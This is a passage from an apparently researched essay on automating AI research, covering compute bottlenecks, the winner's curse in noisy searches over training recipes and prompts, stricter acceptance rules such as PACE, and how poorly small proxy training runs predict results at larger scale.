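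Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, σ, from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. σ is the percentage by which a company raises its compute per researcher when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, and it equals 1/(1 − ρ). Compute and labour can replace each other if σ is above 1, but each is of limited use without the other if σ is below 1.

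Two versions of the model gave opposite results. When the input was raw compute, σ was 2.58, so labour could easily replace compute. When the input was the number of experiments close to the size of the company's largest models, σ was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which means extra labour would not help at all without more experiments. The results differ because companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute while the price of raw compute fell relative to wages and the price of these experiments rose faster than wages. The growing share therefore looks like a switch to a cheaper input in the first version, and like paying more for something companies could not do without in the second.

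The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one-third of training compute for every company and year. A different constant ratio would not change the estimates, but if the ratio shifted over time, they could be badly wrong, especially in the second version. The choice between the two versions also depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones.

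### What past ideas cost

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models, and estimated the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. Half of the innovations would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, and half with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Nine of the 36 needed almost no compute because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, which could be confirmed without a full training run.

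The experiments for the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. An H100 at full speed would do this in 11 hours. Denain and Wu assume that real training reaches perhaps 15% to 35% of full speed, so the experiments would take one H100 about 30 to 75 hours. The budget of 10,000 GPU-hours would cover well over 100 projects of this size.

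These figures cover only the published experiments, not the ideas that failed or the later work to confirm that an idea still helps in large models. In Karpathy's project, the agent ran 35 experiments for each improvement it found. Among the innovations that needed substantial compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the compute a dollar buys grew about 1.3-fold. If the trend continues, the median in 2028 will be 10²⁴ operations, or at least 280,000 H100-hours, for the published experiments behind one idea. Some of this growth may reflect the compute researchers had available rather than what they needed, and Barnett expects that people with less compute would run smaller experiments and stop them sooner.

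Smaller laboratories have shown that this can work. DeepSeek, for example, developed a more efficient form of attention and a widely used reinforcement learning method with less compute than its American rivals had. But Epoch AI notes that richer laboratories have the advantage in testing whether such ideas hold up at larger scale.

### The dispute in 2026

Newer work has not settled the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a broader analysis co-written by Whitfill and Wu, calls Whitfill and Wu's earlier findings on substitution "inconclusive". A more convincing test would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, but it would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper test that asks research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.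 *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a model published in October 2026, leaves out the case where experiments run short of compute.

Cunningham and colleagues also estimated whether AI progress is already self-reinforcing. They calculate that this would require a one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities to raise research productivity by at least 15%. The 15% is 1 divided by 6.5, their estimate of how strongly more efficient algorithms raise the index. They roughly estimate that the actual effect since coding agents arrived is 9% and rising. A shortage of compute for experiments could lower it again, and AI systems that do research compete with experiments for the same chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

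The same analysis predicts that AI will help most where checking a result takes little compute, such as making trained models run faster, and less where it takes a lot, such as designing new architectures. This could produce a "growth spurt" that fades. A kernel that already runs at 50% of the chip's maximum speed can at most double in speed, however many candidates a search tries. After that, further gains have to come from changes that take a training run to score.

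## How noise makes a search select lucky candidates

Noisy scores lead a search to keep lucky candidates, which do worse when retrained. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Its size depends on how noisy the scores are, how much the candidates really differ, and how many the search tries.

### Where the noise comes from

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured how much noise each random choice in a training run causes by training a language model with 300 million parameters five times with new starting parameters, five times with a new data order, and five times with both. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076, 0.0072 and 0.0082, respectively. If the two sources of noise were independent and additive, changing both would give about 0.0105. Five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but the smaller measured figure fits earlier findings that training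 amplifies small disturbances, so changing any one random choice produces most of the final variation. Fixing the data order would therefore remove little of the noise.

*The FID Lottery* (2026) describes the same overlap in image-generating models, whose training also adds random noise to the images at every step. Varying only this noise reproduced 77% of the full standard deviation in FID, a measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones. Varying only the starting parameters reproduced 67%, and varying only the data order reproduced 51%. The spread between seeds did not shrink during training.

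Runs with the same seed can differ too. Computers round the result of each addition, so a sum depends slightly on the order of its terms, and parallel GPUs do not always add numbers in the same order. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), repeated runs of the last stage of training ended with different parameters, although they shared a starting model and a seed. On one small language model, this noise was much smaller than the difference between seeds, according to *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which the AI company Prime Intellect published in August 2026.

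Measuring the trained model adds more noise. A validation set is only a sample of the text a model might be given, so the loss on it differs a little from the loss on all such text. The typical error is the standard deviation of the losses on single texts, divided by the square root of the number of texts. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) separates the two kinds of noise by training a small model with five seeds and subtracting the validation set's share from the spread. Researchers usually quote error bars that cover only the noise from the finite test set. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between training runs was about twice as large. Accuracy on question benchmarks can vary more than loss. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in several benchmarks between 1.3-billion-parameter models that differed only in their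 starting parameters.

The split of the data into training, selection and test sets is also random. Retraining a candidate with new seeds averages out the luck of each run but not the luck of the split, because a candidate that happens to suit the selection data scores well on it every time.

Candidates that call a language model have another source of noise. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, ran a small model several times on the same school maths problems with the same instruction, set to choose the most likely next word every time. Up to 9.8% of the answers still changed between right and wrong, probably because the server grouped the questions differently in each run.

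Researchers know least about the noise in the most important runs, those that train large models. *Signal and Noise* (2025) defines seed noise as the standard deviation across repeated runs of one recipe, but describes it as too expensive to measure for large models. It proposes instead measuring the variation between the last few saved copies of the model from a single run.

### What the best score is worth

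A short derivation shows how much of a winner's score is likely to reflect its true effect. Suppose a search trains each of *n* candidates *k* times and averages each candidate's scores. The candidates' true effects have standard deviation *s*, and one run adds noise with standard deviation σ. Averaging *k* runs reduces the noise to σ/√*k*, so the averaged scores have standard deviation √(*s*² + σ²/*k*).

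Let *m*(*n*) be the expected maximum of *n* random draws from a normal distribution, the bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 1.03 for 4 draws, 1.77 for 16, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. On average, the best score therefore lies √(*s*² + σ²/*k*) × *m*(*n*) above the average candidate. Only part of this lead is real. The real share is

*R* = *s*² / (*s*² + σ²/*k*)

which is the fraction of the variance in scores that comes from true differences between candidates. Multiplying the lead by *R* gives

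expected true gain = *s* × √*R* × *m*(*n*)

If scores are exact, *R* is 1 and the winner is as good as its score indicates. If all candidates are equally good, *R* is 0 and the winner's lead is entirely luck. Adding candidates helps only slowly, since going from 100 to 1,000 raises *m*(*n*) by less than a third. Hu and Tang prove a more general version, in which candidates share part of their error because the search compares all of them with the same current program.

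The formula assumes that the true effects and the noise are both normally distributed, but neither is exactly. In *The FID Lottery*, changing only the data order gave nearly identical results in most runs and occasionally a very bad one. True effects are often lopsided too, with many useless changes, a few very harmful ones and sometimes a large success. If large successes are more common than in a normal distribution, the formula underestimates the chance that a very good score is real.

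The gain is also relative to the average candidate, which may be worse than the program the search already has. If the average change makes the program worse, the winner is an improvement only if its gain is larger than that loss.

### Lucky candidates on the nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a validation loss of 3.28 as efficiently as possible. One track fixes the model and data, and contestants change the optimizer and related settings to reach the target in fewer training steps. Prime Intellect has tested research agents on this track, and METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, has also run agents on the speedrun.

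In Prime Intellect's version, a recipe counts as a record only if its mean loss over eight runs, on seeds the contestant cannot change, is below 3.27859. This is 0.00141 below the target, a margin that a recipe with a true loss of exactly 3.28 would pass by luck about once in a thousand attempts. A normal variable falls more than 3.09 standard deviations below its mean that often, so the margin implies that the loss of a single run has a standard deviation of about 0.0013 (0.00141 × √8 / 3.09). The blogger djdumpling (2026), in *modded nanoGPT WR*, measured 0.00145 over ten runs on a related track that counts seconds instead of steps.

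Suppose a search tries 100 changes that make no difference, with one run each. The luckiest will look about 2.51 × 0.00129 = 0.0032 better than it is. On djdumpling's track, where σ is slightly larger, it will look about 0.0036 better. Cutting 30 of the 1,440 training steps on that track raised the loss by about 0.0038, and a change that made up for this cut set a new record. The luckiest of 100 useless changes would therefore be expected to look almost as good as the change that set the record.

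Small real gains are hard to confirm. To detect a true gain δ with a one-sided 5% test and an 80% chance of success, each of the two recipes needs

2 × (1.645 + 0.842)² × (σ/δ)² runs

For a δ of 0.0005, this comes to 82 runs per recipe, or 104 with djdumpling's σ. A gain of 0.0005 is equivalent to about four of the 1,440 steps, or 0.3% of training time. Gains of roughly this size matter because they add up. The 20 changes Karpathy's agent found saved 11% together, or about half a percent each.

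Repeating runs reduces the number of candidates a search can test. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents used about 14,000 GPU-hours on about 10,000 runs, or 1.4 GPU-hours per run. At that rate, a budget of 10,000 GPU-hours would cover about 7,000 candidates with one run each, but only about 86 with 82 runs each.

Few searches would repeat every candidate that often. The selection formula shows how many repeats are worthwhile. The table is based on 1,000 runs in total, a σ of 0.0013 and true effects with a standard deviation of 0.0005.

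| Runs per candidate | Candidates | How much better than average the winner looks | How much better it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.0045 | 0.0006 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.0021 | 0.0009 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.0016 | 0.0010 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.0013 | 0.0010 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.0008 | 0.0007 |

Running each candidate ten to twenty times gives the best result here, about two-thirds better than running each once. If the true effects were twice as large as the noise, one run each would be best. The best number of repeats therefore depends on the size of the effects, which nobody knows exactly before the search.

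The choice of comparison matters as much as the number of runs. The record-setting recipe in djdumpling's post, which used 30 fewer steps, had a mean loss of 3.27865 over ten runs, against 3.27941 for the old recipe at its full length. This difference is only 1.3 standard errors, so it could easily be luck. (The post reports a *p*-value of 0.0014 for it, but the ten-run figures give that value for a test of whether the new mean is below 3.28.) At the same shortened length, the old recipe's loss was 3.28316, ten standard errors worse than the new one's. The new recipe really is better, although the comparison with the full-length baseline is only weak evidence of this.

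### Searches that keep whatever scores better

Many search loops score each change on a limited test and keep it if the score goes up. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) describes such a search over arrangements of small code-writing models. The search scored each arrangement once on 25 problems, so a single lucky answer could raise its score by four percentage points. When the researchers scored the main configurations again and averaged five runs, the results fell by 5% to 7%. The best arrangement after this re-validation did not come from the search with the highest score.

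Hu and Tang studied the same rule in loops where a language model rewrites its own instructions. They mainly used open models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen family. In each of 20 generations, the model received its current instruction and four questions it had answered wrongly, and wrote four new versions of the instruction. The loop scored these on a fixed selection set of 16, 64 or 256 questions and adopted the best one if it beat the current instruction. The tasks were sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages by topic (Banking77) and solving school maths problems (GSM8K). Hu and Tang measured the real accuracy on another 600 questions that were not used in the loop.

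The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites did. The average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 percentage points, depending on the model and task. When rewrites were scored on 16 questions, only 1% to 51% of each generation's winner's measured lead over the average rewrite was real. The selection formula predicted this share with an average error of 0.064 on a scale from 0 to 1, which fell to 0.034 when Hu and Tang replaced the bell curve with the actual distribution of effects. The bell curve had made scores look too reliable where a few rewrites did very badly.

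Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses before starting the 336 runs of their main experiment. By the end of the runs, the selection score was 13 to 20 points higher than the real accuracy with 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher with 256. On TREC, the larger set also led to better instructions. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 24.2 points with 256 questions and 13.7 with 16. On GSM8K, Hu and Tang found no clear difference between the two. Reported gains were least accurate when there was little room to improve. When a newer Qwen model started from an instruction that was already good, its loops with 16 questions reported gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while the real accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0.

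These loops reuse the same questions in every generation, which the simple formula does not cover. Once a lucky instruction becomes the current one, the next rewrites must beat its inflated score. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. In the loops that used 256 questions, the share of rewrites that scored better than the current instruction fell from 61% in the first generation to 1.7% in the second half of the run. Part of this fall occurred because better instructions are harder to improve. Lock-in blocks some real improvements, but it also blocks many false ones.

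A larger selection set also leaves less of the budget for search. GEPA is a published tool that improves instructions in a similar way. With 16 selection questions, its reported gain on TREC was 38.8 points, but the real gain was 19.2. With 256 questions the reported gain was nearly accurate, but the same budget allowed only about a tenth as many rewrites. With more than double the budget, the real gains were 18.5, 20.4 and 19.0 points for 16, 64 and 256 questions. Many poorly measured attempts therefore did about as well as a few well-measured ones, much like the middle rows of the table above.

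### Stricter rules for accepting a change

A loop could also require more evidence before adopting a change. Hu and Tang compared three such rules with keep-if-better over whole runs with 16 selection questions.

| Rule | When the loop adopts the winning rewrite | Real gain compared with keep-if-better |
|---|---|---|
| Significance test | Its lead is too large to be luck at the 5% level | 7.4 and 12.3 points lower on TREC |
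| Select, then confirm | It wins on one half of the questions and again on the other half | 1.6 points lower on average |
| Calibrated threshold | Its estimated true gain is positive, given how earlier rewrites turned out | 2.1 points lower on average |

The two averages could be due to chance, so these rules may do no harm, but none of the three clearly helped. This is surprising for the calibrated threshold, which has the strongest theoretical support. Let μ be the average true effect of a rewrite, *s* the spread of true effects, and *e* the standard deviation of the measurement error. If the errors are independent, the expected gain from one decision is largest when the loop adopts a rewrite only if its measured gain exceeds −μ*e*²/*s*². A pilot run for the smaller model on TREC gave a μ of −9.4 points and an *s* of 7.1. If the error variance is 0.1 per question, near the middle of the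 range that Hu and Tang observed, the threshold is about 12 points with 16 questions and 0.7 points with 256. In both cases, the model has to answer at least two more questions correctly with the rewrite than with the current instruction.

This threshold is optimal for one decision on fresh questions. Over a whole run, lock-in probably makes keep-if-better stricter than it looks, so an extra hurdle mostly blocks real improvements. Hu and Tang did not isolate lock-in as the cause. They also tried drawing new questions in every generation, which did not raise the final gain in the one setting they tested, with three runs.

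In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) reached a more favourable result for strict rules, using a test that works like a series of bets. The loop runs the old and new instructions on the same questions and ignores those where both are right or both are wrong. The stake starts at 1, grows by half each time only the new instruction is right, and halves each time only the old one is right. The loop adopts the change as soon as the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. If the new instruction is no better, the stake does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This holds even though the loop checks the result after every question and can stop at any time.

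ZayxShawn tested the rule on Qwen models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, using 40 questions for selection and a separate 120 to check each decision. In one experiment, the starting instruction contained a harmful sentence, so removing it was a large and known improvement. Keep-if-better adopted three or more changes per run, and 30% to 42% of those changes brought no real gain. PACE adopted only the removal and used about 18% fewer evaluations. An ordinary paired test did equally well. In another experiment, no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied at random. Keep-if-better adopted 13 to 21 changes per run, 72% to 100% of them useless, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE adopted fewer than one change per run.

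These experiments suit a cautious rule because they contain either one obvious improvement or none. Hu and Tang's TREC runs offered several moderate improvements, and there caution hurt results considerably. ZayxShawn saw the same effect in a milder version of the first experiment, where the available gain was 18 points. PACE achieved 14 of them, while keep-if-better achieved all 18 but also adopted some useless changes. PACE's guarantee also applies to each candidate separately, so a search that tested 100 worthless candidates could still adopt up to five of them on average.

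Small gains in training recipes would be a harder case. Suppose a search compared two recipes in pairs of training runs and applied PACE's betting rule to the results. With a σ of 0.0013, a recipe with a true gain of 0.0005 would win about 61% of the pairs. But the stake grows in the long run only if the new recipe wins more than 63% of them, because a loss shrinks the stake more than a win grows it. PACE would therefore reject this real gain almost half the time, however many runs it had. Smaller bets would avoid this, but the test would then need about 130 pairs, more than the 82 runs per recipe of the ordinary test. Under any acceptance rule, the number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect relative to the noise.

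Measuring a loop's true gain is easier than making every decision correctly. Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions on 64 questions not used for selection. For a loop with 16 selection questions, this increased the amount of evaluation by a tenth. It removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. The remaining error is still about as large as a typical gain, and distinguishing gains of a few points from noise would take a few hundred questions.

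According to *Lineage Is Memory* (2026), an audit by Yang and Shi examined 27 systems that improve their own code or settings for recommending and ranking items. None came with a measure of how much results varied between separate runs on a test set the search never used, or with a comparison against random changes on the same budget.

### Where the effects are larger than the noise

The remaining option is to search where good ideas make a large difference. In *EvoRank*, Patel and Patel (2026) ran the same program search on two versions of one problem. It selected noise in one and found real improvements in the other. The data covered 399,000 hotel search queries from the travel company Expedia. For each query, a model has to rank the hotels so that the ones the user clicked or booked come first. The main score, NDCG@10, rates the top ten places on a scale from 0 to 1. The program search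 trained each candidate on a small part of the data and scored it on 1,600 other queries, which took 5 to 40 seconds. Patel and Patel then scored the winners on about 60,000 held-out queries.

In the first campaign, the language model could rewrite only the training objective, the code that determines how strongly each ranking mistake changes the model being trained. Scores rose steadily during the search, but on the held-out queries the best new objective beat its starting program by only 0.0002, a difference easily explained by chance. A random search with the same budget did as well or better, and ordinary tuning of the standard method beat both.

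Removing a single component from the new objectives changed the score by 0.0005 to 0.008, and usually by less than 0.005. The selection score had a 95% interval of ±0.007 to ±0.009, or a standard deviation of about 0.004, so most components had an effect of about one standard deviation or less. Expert knowledge in the prompt made the search faster but did not improve the held-out results, and neither did more detailed feedback on each candidate. Scoring on 6,000 queries instead of 1,600 halved the noise and tripled the gain that remained on held-out data.

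Before the second campaign, Patel and Patel checked whether the new search space offered effects that were large enough compared with the noise. They built one candidate by hand from published solutions to a 2013 competition on the same data, and required its gain to be at least 2.5 times the noise. It passed with a gain of 0.013, which meets the requirement only if "noise" means roughly the standard deviation, since a noise of 0.007 would have required a gain of 0.0175. Building the candidate also exposed errors that leaked information about the bookings into the model's inputs, before any search could exploit them.

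The language model could now rewrite the whole pipeline, including the input features, the choice of models and the way of combining them. Three runs of 50 rounds, at about $10 each, gave these results:

| | Score during the search | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting pipeline | 0.4218 | 0.4222 |
| Standard method, tuned | 0.4330 | 0.4296 |
| First run | 0.4356 | 0.4316 |
| Second run | 0.4359 | 0.4322 |
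| Third run | 0.4398 | 0.4352 |

About 70% of the gain over the starting pipeline remained on held-out queries. The third run beat the tuned standard method by 0.0057 (95% interval 0.0041 to 0.0073). It also ranked booked hotels better, but its gain in revenue was within the noise. Two other search algorithms with twice the budget did no better than these three runs.

The evidence comes from one dataset with three runs per condition, and the prompt for the second campaign already mentioned the kinds of features that had passed the check, so the search did not discover them by itself. Even so, the check takes few resources and shows how large *s* is compared with σ, which the selection formula leaves open. It requires someone to build a good candidate by hand, which is easier on a problem with 13 years of published solutions than on a new one.

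Patel and Patel also trained the pipeline from the second run on 280,000 queries, and the verdict changed twice:

| Trained on the full data | Held-out score |
|---|---|
| Standard method, tuned on the small sample | 0.4349 |
| Discovered pipeline, tuned on the small sample | 0.4490 |
| Standard method, tuned again on the full data | 0.4544 |
| Discovered pipeline with the standard method's new settings | 0.4619 |

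With the old settings, the discovered pipeline easily beat the standard method. Retuning the standard method put it ahead, because the best settings depend on the amount of data. When both had comparable settings, the pipeline was ahead again, by 0.0075, of which 0.0043 came from its features and 0.0032 from combining two models. On the competition's hidden test set, the pipeline would have placed 20th of 340 teams, and the retuned standard method 30th. Patel and Patel think much of the remaining gap to the winners comes from features that help only with the full data, which a search on a small sample cannot find however often it repeats its measurements.

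## When findings from small training runs fail at larger scale

Repeating a small training run many times shows precisely how well an idea works at that scale, but a developer of a large model needs to know whether it also helps at the target scale. A proxy run, which is a smaller or shorter training run that stands in for one at the target scale, can take little compute and score almost the same with every seed, yet still put ideas in the wrong order for the target scale. Patel and Patel's hotel-ranking programs, for example, ranked in a different order on the full data than on the small sample.

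### What a proxy ranking is worth

The selection formula can account for this with one more number, *r*, the correlation across ideas between an idea's effect in the proxy run and its effect at target scale. The proxy ranks the ideas perfectly if *r* is 1 and does no better than chance if *r* is 0. According to *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025), the best measurement to make on a small model is likewise the one that correlates most strongly with the large model's results.

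On average, the winner's true effect in the proxy lies √*R* × *m*(*n*) standard deviations above that of the average idea. If effects at both scales are normally distributed, an idea that is one standard deviation better than average in the proxy is on average *r* standard deviations better at target scale. This gives

expected gain at target scale = *r* × √*R* × *s* × *m*(*n*)

where *s* is now the standard deviation of the effects at target scale. Repeating runs moves *R* towards 1 but leaves *r* unchanged.

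Suppose a proxy has no noise, so *R* is 1, and *r* is 0.3. Picking the best of 100 ideas gives an expected gain of 0.3 × 2.51 × *s*, or about 0.75*s*. Picking the best of three ideas scored at target scale, also without noise, gives 0.85*s*. If a proxy run takes 3% of the compute of a full run, the two options use about the same compute, but the three full runs have the larger expected gain. Matching that gain would take about 250 proxy runs, and matching ten full runs would take several million, because *m*(*n*) grows so slowly.

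The table shows how quickly this changes as *r* rises. The second column is the chance that the proxy ranks two randomly chosen ideas correctly, which is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π.

| *r* | Pairs in the right order | Gain from 100 noiseless proxy runs | Ideas to score at target scale for the same gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.75*s* | 2 to 3 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 1.25*s* | 6 |
| 0.75 | 77% | 1.88*s* | 20 |
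| 0.92 | 87% | 2.31*s* | 58 |

### Why rankings change with scale

Short training runs favor programs that make fast early progress. In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rewrite the training program of a small language model so that it reached a set quality with less time, less data or fewer updates. Each candidate trained for at most ten minutes. The team then trained six of the winning programs and the original from scratch for an hour. After 30 minutes, one program that had won on data use had a validation loss that the original needed about 48 minutes and 76% more data to reach. The four programs that had won on time or data stayed ahead until between 42 and 51 minutes, but after an hour all six were behind the original, with losses 0.8% to 5.1% higher.

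Much of the failure came from the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Training programs usually lower it towards zero by the end of a run, and the agents had tuned this schedule for short runs. In one program, the learning rate reached zero after about 24 minutes, so the loss was the same after an hour as after half an hour.

The ideas in these programs transferred to larger scale better than the programs did. Chen, Ge and colleagues collected the ideas from all their searches and gave them to an agent for a new search with hour-long runs. The resulting program reached a loss of 0.9112, compared with 0.9295 for the original at the same model size. Some of this gain may come from searching with hour-long runs rather than from the ideas.

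The best learning rate also depends on the size of the model. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), the best learning rate for small image classifiers changed about tenfold as layer width increased from 256 to 8,192 units. At the narrowest network's best rate, the widest network did very badly or failed to train. The best batch size, the amount of data the model processes before each update, depends on the length of training. According to *scaling laws*, a guide to Karpathy's language model training project nanochat, it grows with the number of training tokens (the word fragments a model reads) to the power 0.383. Training on ten times as many tokens requires a batch about 2.4 times as large, so the best batch size from a five-minute run would be too small for a long one.

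Regularization, which makes it harder for a model to memorize its training data, can change from harmful to helpful. It tends to help when a model has few examples for its size and to hurt when it has many. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, let an agent design an image classifier for ten weeks. The agent first worked with a model of 5.8 million parameters on CIFAR-10, then with one of 22 million on CIFAR-100, which has as many images but 100 categories instead of ten. Three of its findings reversed:

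| Technique | Effect on accuracy, small model | Effect on accuracy, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup (blends pairs of training images) | −0.68 points | +0.77 points |
| Label smoothing (trains the model to be slightly less certain) | −0.13 points | +0.30 points |
| Drop-path (skips random layers during training) | −0.46 points | +0.60 points |

The agent ran each test once, so the label smoothing result may be noise, but the other two reversals are larger. The agent had carried the old settings over to the larger model and retested them only after the researchers told it to.

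Some failures appear only at larger scale, so repeating the small run, however many times, would not reveal them. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, tested HybridNorm, which moves one of the steps that keep the signals inside a transformer at a steady size. It was one of the two clearest improvements in a model with 1.2 billion parameters and 24 layers. In a model with 3 billion parameters and 28 layers, training broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500 with each of three seeds. Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure to a known weakness of this design, which lets the signals grow from layer to layer until training becomes unstable.

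### Rules for copying settings to larger models

The shifting learning rate is the best understood of these problems, and *Tensor Programs V* offers a remedy for it. Take a tiny network with *n* units that turns an input *x* into

*f*(*x*) = (*v*₁*u*₁ + *v*₂*u*₂ + … + *v*ₙ*u*ₙ) × *x*

In the usual setup, each *u* starts as a random number with variance 1 and each *v* as one with variance 1/*n*, so the output starts at about the size of *x* whatever the width. One training step changes each *v* to *v* + θ*u*, where θ depends on the data and is proportional to the learning rate. This adds θ(*u*₁² + … + *u*ₙ²), or about θ*n*, to the sum *u*₁*v*₁ + … + *u*ₙ*v*ₙ. At the same learning rate, the step therefore changes the output about 100 times as much in a network 100 times as wide.

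The paper's rules, called the Maximal Update Parametrization or muP, remove such factors. For this network, they divide the learning rate of the *v*s by *n*, so that one step adds about θ at any width. Researchers can then tune a small model and copy its settings to a large one. A 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 trained with settings tuned on a 40-million-parameter model beat the published results for that size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model. Some of the improvement may be due to poor settings in the original.

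The theory covers changes in width. For depth, batch size and training length the evidence is only experimental, and regularization settings do not carry over. The rules also differ between optimizers, so the team had to work them out for Adam, the most common one, after earlier work had covered a simpler method. If a program search invented a new optimizer, someone would have to derive its rules or tune it again at each size.

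### How well small runs have predicted larger ones

Human researchers' ideas also often fail to carry over. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, rebuilt more than 40 published changes to the transformer in one codebase and tested them in models of about 223 million parameters. Most gave no meaningful improvement. The changes that helped tended to be minor, to make the model larger or slower, or to come from the codebase used for the tests. The team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new code, and all six who replied confirmed it was correct. The study tested transfer between codebases and tasks at one model size, but a program search that runs in a single small codebase faces the same risk.

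Narang and colleagues kept the training settings fixed, so they may have missed some good ideas. They tried 25 configurations of one design that had done badly, and Zhao and colleagues note that 23 of them still did worse than the standard transformer.

Zhao and colleagues then ran a similar test on 19 newer changes (they count 20 by including the unchanged baseline). They trained each model on about 23 billion tokens, measured its accuracy on 12 benchmarks, and estimated the noise from three baseline runs with different random seeds. At 1.2 billion parameters, six changes were worse than the baseline, seven were within the noise and six looked better. After a correction for the number of changes tested, only two of those six still counted as improvements, one of which was HybridNorm.

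Zhao and colleagues also trained the most promising changes at 3 billion parameters. All seven that had scored above the baseline and finished training were still better, and two clear failures were still worse. But the change that ranked first of the seven at the smaller size fell to sixth, and a combination that had been within the noise came first. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.27 between the two sizes, although the scores in its table give −0.43. With only seven changes, mostly trained once each, neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

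The same scores have a rank correlation of +0.52 across all ten models that finished at both sizes, including the baseline and the two failures. A proxy easily separates large failures from reasonable ideas, but it may not show which reasonable idea is best. As a search improves, its remaining candidates become more alike, and *r* among them probably falls.

The choice of metric matters as well as the size of the model. Replacing one standard step in the transformer's attention mechanism with a simpler function raised validation loss by only 2.4%, but benchmark accuracy fell by 16 percentage points. A search using only loss would have rated the change as only slightly worse than the original.

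Predictions about training data have been more accurate. *DataDecide* (2025) trained models on 25 collections of text. For about 80% of pairs of collections, the models with 150 million parameters gave the same order as the models with 1 billion. If effects are normally distributed, this corresponds to a correlation of about *r* = 0.81 between the two scales.

That comparison used the same training settings for every collection, whereas a company would tune the settings for the data it chose. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, therefore tuned each large model separately for each of 23 data recipes, which took more than 20,000 training runs in total. When the small models used standard learning rates, their rankings correlated below 0.75 with those of the tuned larger model. Raising the learning rate slightly reversed the order of two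 versions of the same dataset.

Wang and colleagues explain this with a formula for how much one update changes the validation loss:

change in loss ≈ −η × (*g*_val · *g*) + ½η² × *g*ᵀ*Hg*

Here η is the learning rate, *g* is the direction in which the training data pushes the model, *g*_val is the direction that would improve the validation loss, and *H* describes the curvature of the loss. The first term measures how well the training data matches the validation data, and it ranks datasets similarly in small and large models. The second term depends more on the particular model and grows with the square of η. At learning rates far below normal, the first term dominates, and the correlation rose above 0.92. This makes small runs much more useful for choosing data. Using such low rates would probably not help a search for optimizers or learning rate schedules, because those matter mainly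 at normal learning rates.

*Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.90 between the rankings of five hyperparameter settings on a model with 0.5 billion parameters and on one with 7 billion. With only five settings, a random ranking would do this well about 4% of the time. Some high learning rates that worked in the small model made the large one overfit.

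| What the small runs ranked | Proxy and target size (parameters) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 25 text collections | 150 million, 1 billion | About 80% of pairs |
| 23 data recipes, standard learning rate | 70–125 million, about 770 million | Rank correlation below 0.75 |
| 23 data recipes, very low learning rate | 70–125 million, about 770 million | Rank correlation above 0.92 |
| Five reinforcement learning settings | 0.5 billion, 7 billion | Rank correlation 0.90 |
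| Seven promising transformer changes | 1.2 billion, 3 billion | Rank correlation −0.27 |

None of these targets is close to the size of a leading laboratory's models. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites one larger success, in which researchers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs that used 1,000 times less compute. This was easier than ranking many different ideas, because validation loss falls steadily as models and datasets grow, so the researchers could extend a smooth curve. The paper also points out that larger runs are needed to check whether predictions from small runs hold at larger scale.

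### Lion and overfitting to the proxy

*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes a program search at Google for a better optimizer. The search started from AdamW, a standard version of Adam, and made random edits instead of using a language model. Each candidate trained a small model for at most 20 minutes on one chip, but the optimizer was meant for training runs more than 10,000 times as large. One search used 100 chips for three days and generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs, but it had to run only a tenth of them because the rest were equivalent to earlier ones.

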